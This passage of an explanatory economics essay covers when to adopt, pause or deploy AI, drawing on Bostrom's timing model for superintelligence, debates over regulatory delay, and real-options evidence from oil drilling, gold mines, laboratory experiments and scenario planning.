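|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
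| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each entry is the share of the economy that should adopt in the first period. At 36%, planners with the same beliefs about the danger would choose anything from no adoption to full adoption, depending on how they expect to learn and whether they can reverse course. When adoption is irreversible but people can learn only by adopting, the best choice is often partial adoption, which is effectively a very large pilot.

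Gans mainly considers harms that society can notice and survive, such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks. His argument doesn't apply to a harm that would leave nobody able to respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it, but makes an exception for those who are very worried.

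### When waiting costs lives

In both of these models, delay means that people enjoy the benefits later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that many people now alive would never enjoy them, because they would die first. He considers only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and assumes that superintelligence could stop ageing. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching at once would then increase life expectancy if

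(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

If safety research reduces the risk each year, it may be better to wait. Let p be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

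t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or today if the formula gives a negative number. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
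| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom then separates the time needed to build the system from any pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one case, AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%. Risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year. The best pause is about nine months. If the planner could also speed up development, the best plan, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build the system immediately and pause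 for 1.3 years.

He also lets the planner run safety tests, which safer systems pass more often. As in the staged plan, the planner then needs a policy for responding to results instead of a fixed date. In one scenario, testing raises expected utility while doubling the average delay from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowering the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it also raises expected utility, but it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

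The moral assumption affects these results more than any technical one. If a planner cared only about humanity's survival into the far future, individual deaths would no longer count against delay, and only the chance of extinction from other causes would. If that chance is 0.1% a year, today's AI risk is 20%, and safety improves by 10% a year throughout, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 29 years. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his describes the person-affecting view as one part of a fuller view, not the position he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

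The same difference explains why a larger benefit makes Bostrom's planner more impatient, while faster growth makes Acemoglu and Lensman's planner more cautious. Acemoglu and Lensman model a single household that lives forever, so nobody misses the benefits because of a delay. In Bostrom's model, about one person in forty loses the chance of a vastly longer life if deployment is delayed by a year.

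Bostrom's planner also has no rival. His recommended pause comes when a system is ready to deploy, which is when Tan expects a sprint. Bostrom suggests that a leading developer could use its lead for extra precautions, but estimates that any lead is now only a few months. A developer three months ahead can't pause for nine months without being overtaken, unless its competitors agree to pause too. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

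### Delaying the rule or delaying the deployment

People use option value to argue for opposite policies on AI. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses it to argue for delaying regulation. A government that passes a law today may regulate the wrong thing, he argues, so it should count the lost flexibility against the law. He adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, because American agencies and courts can already use consumer protection, product recall and discrimination law. Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same logic to the technology and conclude that society should delay deployment in dangerous sectors until it knows more.

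Which argument is stronger depends on whether the rule or the deployment is harder to undo. Suppose a regulator will know in a year whether a new use of AI is harmful. A ban would be easy to lift, so banning a harmless use would cause a loss of 5, but the harm would be permanent, so allowing a harmful use would cause a loss of 60. The regulator should then impose the ban if the probability of harm is above 5/65, or about 8%. Now suppose instead that a ban would be almost impossible to repeal and would cause a loss of 50 if the use were harmless, but that the regulator could stop a harmful use after a year with a loss of only 6. The regulator should then impose the ban only if the probability of harm is above 50/56, or about 89%.

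Rinehart's case is therefore strongest for harms that appear early and stop when the use stops. He also says detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but he gives no argument for this in the article, and detecting a harm helps only if someone can still respond. The break-in at Hugging Face gave regulators the kind of evidence he recommends waiting for, but only after the damage was done. While regulators wait, developers continue to deploy and customers may come to depend on their systems.

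Governments can make a rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date, and a deployment easier to undo by requiring deployers to keep a working alternative. Gans recommends matching such measures to the chosen pace of adoption. If a government encourages early adoption, it should strengthen its ability to limit harm afterwards, and if it delays adoption, it should make sure somebody does the research the delay is meant to allow.

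## How the methods perform in practice

The organisation in the AI example always carries out the plan its analysts calculate. Real managers may commit too early, keep a failing project going, or write scenarios that don't affect their decisions. Most of the evidence on timing comes from oil, gas and metals, because researchers can see both the price managers respond to and the date they act in those industries.

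### When firms drill

A firm with a producing well can often drill more wells nearby whenever it likes. Under McDonald and Siegel's rule, the firm should wait longer to drill when the oil price becomes more volatile, whereas the ordinary NPV rule does not account for volatility.

Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested the real options prediction that firms delay investment when uncertainty rises, using data on drilling in Texas oil fields that each had a single operator. He measured expected volatility from the prices of options on oil futures and compared the firms' drilling with the optimal drilling in a model of their investment problem. The firms responded to changes in volatility about as much as the theory prescribes. Option prices also explained their behaviour better than past oil price movements did, which suggests that the firms were looking ahead.

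Kellogg also found that a firm would lose an economically significant amount by ignoring changes in volatility. McDonald and Siegel's rule gives a rough idea of the size of the loss. For a project that costs 100 and is worth 100 today, with both rates at 4%, doubling volatility from 20% to 40% raises the best trigger from 200 to about 373. A firm that keeps its trigger at 200 holds an option worth 38.8 instead of 45.2, a loss of 14%.

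Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012 and also found that firms drilled less when uncertainty about the oil price rose. The pattern held through a large change in technology, as the industry adopted horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid.

The evidence from copper mining is more mixed. Canadian mining firms' decisions about capacity fit option theory better than the NPV rule, but elsewhere in the industry greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price at which many mines went ahead. This may be because mines take years to develop. An owner who waits for a high price may miss it, while one who starts early can still stop if the price falls.

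Firms also watch each other. *Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2019) covers 2,853 shale gas sites in Oklahoma, where a firm that had drilled one well could add others at an average cost of $4.7 million each. The right to add wells lasted as long as the first one produced, typically 20 to 40 years. When drilling by other firms on adjacent sites was one standard deviation higher, a firm was 10.9% to 38.2% more likely to drill, depending on the estimation method. This effect was as important as those of gas prices and volatility.

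Neighbouring firms might drill at the same time only because they share the same good rock. To account for this, Décaire and colleagues used the fact that no firm can drill all its profitable sites at once. A firm is likely to drill a site early if it has few better ones, and to leave an equally good site for later if it has many. Firms still responded when these rankings led a neighbour to drill. They responded most to experienced neighbours, whose public filings show how deep they drilled and which fracturing methods they used. This fits learning better than blind imitation, though a firm might also choose to imitate its most experienced neighbour.

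The standard model did not predict drilling dates accurately. Its predictions came much closer once Décaire and colleagues let a firm's estimate of its gas depend on its neighbours' drilling. They could expect some improvement, because they already knew that neighbours' drilling was related to the firm's own.

All these studies record when firms acted but contain little evidence of how they decided. A manager who had never heard of real options, but demanded a larger profit margin whenever markets were volatile, would drill at about the same times as one who calculated option values.

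### When firms close mines

Closing a gold mine is also a real option, and the owner can sometimes reverse it. Because closing and reopening both cost money, the theory predicts two trigger prices. The owner should close an open mine only when the gold price falls well below the cost of production, and reopen it only when the price rises well above that cost. Between the two triggers, the owner should leave the mine as it is, so whether it is open depends on past prices. Economists call this hysteresis.

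*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Owners attributed 86 closures to a low gold price, but reopened mines for economic reasons only 10 times. As gold fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, the share of usable mines that owners had closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened.

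The next table gives their estimates of the chance that a mine is open this year. The first row is for a mine that is average in every other respect.

| Change from the average | Open last year | Closed last year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 an ounce higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| Variable costs one standard deviation higher | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| Fixed costs one standard deviation higher | 97.5% | 34.0% |

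Higher fixed costs keep mines open because a closed mine still needs maintenance, and Moel and Tufano used fixed costs as a proxy for the cost of that maintenance. Owners were also slightly more likely to keep an open mine going when the gold price was more volatile. This result best distinguishes option theory from its rivals, since a manager who recalculated the NPV every year would ignore volatility. However, the evidence for it is fairly weak, and Moel and Tufano found no reliable effect of volatility for closed mines.

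They then fitted the model to data up to 1996 and used it to predict which mines would be open in 1997. It was right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for a forecast that every mine would stay as it was, but they could not establish statistically that the model was better. It correctly predicted 78% of the openings and closings, all of which the no-change forecast missed. Leaving out volatility made the predictions substantially worse.

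The study provides more evidence about closing than about reopening, because so few mines reopened. Moel and Tufano also had no direct data on the costs of closing and reopening, which create the two triggers in the theory. As substitutes, they used the mine's original construction cost and whether it was underground, but neither had a clear effect. They claimed strong support for the theory in the draft, but in the published article, *When Are Real Options Exercised?* (Moel, 2002), they called the model a useful descriptor of what mine owners do.

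### Whether firms stop too late

Hysteresis makes it hard to tell whether an owner who keeps a mine open at a loss is sensibly waiting for the price to recover or doesn't want to admit a mistake. Moel and Tufano acknowledge that any reason for keeping a mine open can enter the model as an extra closing cost, so the model can fit almost any delay.

The study examined factors that should not matter if the owner judged each mine on its own merits. One was the cost of running the firm's other mines. A firm had about a 3.8% chance of closing an open mine in a given year if those costs were average, and about a 7.4% chance if they were one standard deviation higher. Firms with higher overall profits were also somewhat less likely to close a mine.

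A firm's other mines influenced its decision to close one. Mines in other states had as much influence as mines nearby, which is evidence against shared equipment as the explanation. Moel and Tufano suspected that the cause was how firms divide money among their projects. A firm with profitable mines elsewhere may keep a bad one open too long. Or perhaps only such firms can afford to wait for a recovery, in which case poorer firms are closing mines too early. The data can't distinguish the two explanations. Firms with several mines were more likely to close the smaller ones, which is some evidence against the idea that managers hide small failures among large successes.

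The models of group decisions described earlier predict that a project will run too long if several people have to agree to end it. Although 28% of the mines belonged to more than one firm, none of the five measures of shared ownership that Moel and Tufano tried had a significant effect on closures. This may be because co-owners of a gold mine all watch the same gold price and have little to disagree about. Partners in an AI project could disagree about what the same pilot results mean.

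Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2004 that open-ended projects make poor real options because firms rarely abandon them. A gold mine has only one purpose, so when it loses money, its manager can't easily claim that it was meant for something else. But supporters of a new technology can respond to a failed trial by proposing another use, and each new trial may look cheap compared with what the organisation has already spent.

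If each trial costs 10 and a success is worth 60, a trial is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in six. If the true chance is 10%, each trial loses 4 on average, and an organisation that allows up to five trials, stopping at the first success, expects to lose about 16. Nobody decides whether to accept that total loss, because each trial is approved separately as a request for 10.

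McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow defended a broader use of real options in reply to Adner and Levinthal. There is a good case for this, because people sometimes find the best use of a technology only after the first has failed. Sildenafil disappointed its developers as a heart drug before it became Viagra. If each trial in the example had a 25% chance of success, running up to five trials would gain about 15 on average, and stopping after the first failure would forgo most of that gain.

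The disagreement is therefore partly about how often a second or third use succeeds, but an organisation can set a limit without resolving it. If its managers think that chances of 10% and 25% are equally likely, they should pay for one trial and, if it fails, a second. After two failures, the average chance of success drops to about 16%, just below one in six, so they should stop. They should write down this limit before the first trial, when nobody has a failure to explain.

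### Learning to wait

A laboratory can remove the pressures of a real firm and show whether people understand the value of waiting. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave subjects a chance to pay a fixed cost C for an opportunity whose value moved at random and which could disappear at any moment. The best rule was to invest when the value first reached

V* = (1 + w*) × C,

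where w* is the extra margin that makes waiting worthwhile. It depends on the average growth of the value, its volatility and the risk that the opportunity disappears. In the earlier example with a cost of 100 and a trigger of 200, w* would be 1.

When the correct margin was low, the subjects invested close to the best level. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, although they did wait for higher values in the treatments where, in theory, they should. By the last 20 rounds, they had come close to the best level at medium and high margins too. A 2007 draft of the research, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson), reports 69 subjects, who each played 80 rounds.

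People may learn slowly because investing a little too early loses them little money. The next table applies McDonald and Siegel's formula to a project that costs 100 and is worth 100 today, with both rates at 4% and volatility at 20%.

| Trigger the firm uses | Value of the option |
|---|---|
| 110 | 8.3 |
| 125 | 16.0 |
| 150 | 22.2 |
| 200 (best) | 25.0 |
| 300 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 18.8 |

A firm that invests at 150 loses only 11% of what the option is worth, and random movements in value could easily hide that loss for years. A firm that invests at 110 loses two-thirds of it. A manager with no time to work out the best trigger can therefore do fairly well by demanding a generous margin, because setting the trigger 90 too low loses more than setting it 100 too high.

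The experiment also helps explain why drilling firms do so well. They make similar decisions about many wells and soon see the results. An executive who approves one large AI deployment every few years gets far less practice than the experiment's 60 rounds. If the laboratory result applies to such executives, they will tend to commit too early, especially when waiting is most valuable.

### What scenario planning changes

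Researchers who study scenario planning have no market benchmark, such as a daily gold price, to compare managers' decisions with. The 2026 special issue of *California Management Review* introduced by Chermack and colleagues contains four articles. According to the editors' descriptions, none compares decisions made with scenarios to similar decisions made without them.

The broadest evidence is Wade and others' study of Australian climate reports from 24 companies. Only some of the companies could point to a definite change in their investments, business model or risk management, and most gave little information about how their scenarios had informed strategy. The companies wrote these reports to meet disclosure requirements, so they may have used scenarios in ways they did not publish. But Wade and others also warn that a company may learn very little from scenarios it hires consultants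 to write for a report.

The NASA study, by contrast, covers only one organisation, but in detail, because one of its two authors had worked for NASA for over thirty years. The leaders of the Johnson Space Center rejected the planning team's scenarios in 2006, but the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. The authors credit the scenarios with helping to start these changes. They may be right, but NASA also began paying private companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, which gave the centre another reason to look for commercial partners. An insider who believes in the project is also likely to notice its influence.

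In the third article, Sadler-Smith and Metz combine research on intuition with research on scenarios and offer practical advice. They distinguish expert intuition, which comes from seeing many similar situations, from a hunch that connects weak signals in a new way. Expert intuition can make planners assume that business will continue as usual, which is a particular risk with a technology that changes quickly. This gives planners a reason to test their intuitions, but the editors report no trial of the article's recommendations.

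Chermack and colleagues cite other studies with more encouraging findings, including that scenario planning helped leaders develop more flexible strategies and increased trust among participants. These findings are about what people thought and planned, and more flexibility is not always better. In the AI example, the imperfect pilot was worth 17.2 and committing at once 20.5. If a workshop had led the organisation to choose the pilot, its strategy would have been more flexible but worth 3.3 less.

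The editors describe scenario planning as "somewhat elusive to define and measure despite its proven advantages", but the evidence in the special issue is too weak to call these advantages proven. They also acknowledge that scenario quality varies widely and that researchers have no standard objective way to assess it. Some of the six editors have a professional interest in the method, including Chermack, who directs a scenario planning institute. Scenarios may still work, but it is unclear how much they help and which kind helps most.

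### Whether the combination does better

In the fourth article of the special issue, Smit and Moraitis combine scenarios with real options and game theory, which they call "option games". Planners define the decision, identify the other players, list the trends and uncertainties, solve the resulting game and then test its assumptions. Smit and Moraitis applied the method to an airport that could expand in stages and to a mining company's strategy for buying other firms. Like the earlier gas field and cancer drug examples, these applications come from people proposing or using the method themselves. They show that analysts can carry out the combined analysis, but not what the same managers would have decided with scenarios or real options alone.

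Chermack and colleagues list designing, testing and comparing such hybrid methods as opportunities for future research. In 2026, this work still largely remains to be done, more than twenty years after Miller and Waller wrote about combining scenarios with real options.

Studies of flood defences, such as the two dike studies described earlier, make more systematic comparisons, but mostly inside models. In these models, the analysts choose the futures, when information arrives and how planners respond. A staged plan will do well if they assume that warnings come in time and that somebody acts on them. A simulation can identify the conditions under which staging would be worthwhile, but not how often real organisations meet them. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan offers some real experience of monitoring and revision, but it is a single case with no comparison group.

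Jan Kwakkel raised a more basic problem in 2020, when he examined whether real options analysis suits climate adaptation under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Kellogg's study uses a volatility that traders have already estimated. For sea levels in 2100 or AI capabilities in 2030, an analyst who wants a single option value has to supply the probabilities, and a more elaborate model doesn't improve them. The objection is weaker when planners only calculate the probabilities at which the best choice changes, but they still have to assume that they know the main outcomes and what each would be worth.

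Researchers could test the methods fairly by giving similar teams the same decision, randomly assigning each team to use scenarios, real options, both or neither, and comparing the results. If combining the methods raised the share of sound decisions to 80%, from 70% with either method alone, researchers would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. Few organisations make that many large deployments, and the results would take years to arrive. Laboratory decisions about invented projects would cost less, and researchers could at least measure how many useful options each team finds and whether it follows its own rule for stopping.

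### From oil wells to AI systems

The drilling studies are the strongest evidence that firms can time investments roughly as the theory predicts, but the firms had advantages that an organisation deploying AI lacks. They could look up the price of oil every day and infer its expected volatility from traded options. They also had a long time to act. A shale firm that waits a year still has its gas and usually its lease, whereas an organisation that waits a year to deploy an AI system may find that a better version has replaced it. The size of the drilling firms' response to uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to how AI buyers will behave.

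The finding that firms learn from their neighbours probably carries over better. In the AI example, the plan is worth 30.5 to an organisation that runs a perfect pilot and 40.5 to one that can wait a year and read another organisation's results. If two similar organisations each wait for the other to go first, neither may learn anything. If they share the cost and results of one pilot, the plan is worth 35.5 to each. Oklahoma's drillers had less of this problem because the rules required them to publish details of their wells. Organisations that test AI systems can usually keep disappointing results to themselves, so the pilots that others hear about may be unusually successful.

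Evidence on stopping is the hardest to transfer to AI deployment. A mine owner can compare the gold price with the cost of production, but an organisation with a failing AI system can always hope that the next version will fix it. That hope will sometimes be justified, because AI systems improve quickly. But the prospect of improvement also makes the project more open-ended, and Adner and Levinthal expected firms to have the most trouble stopping open-ended projects. Flood planners may need decades to find out whether they stopped or committed at the right time, while an organisation that deploys AI could learn this within a year or two if it recorded what it expected and when it had agreed to stop.
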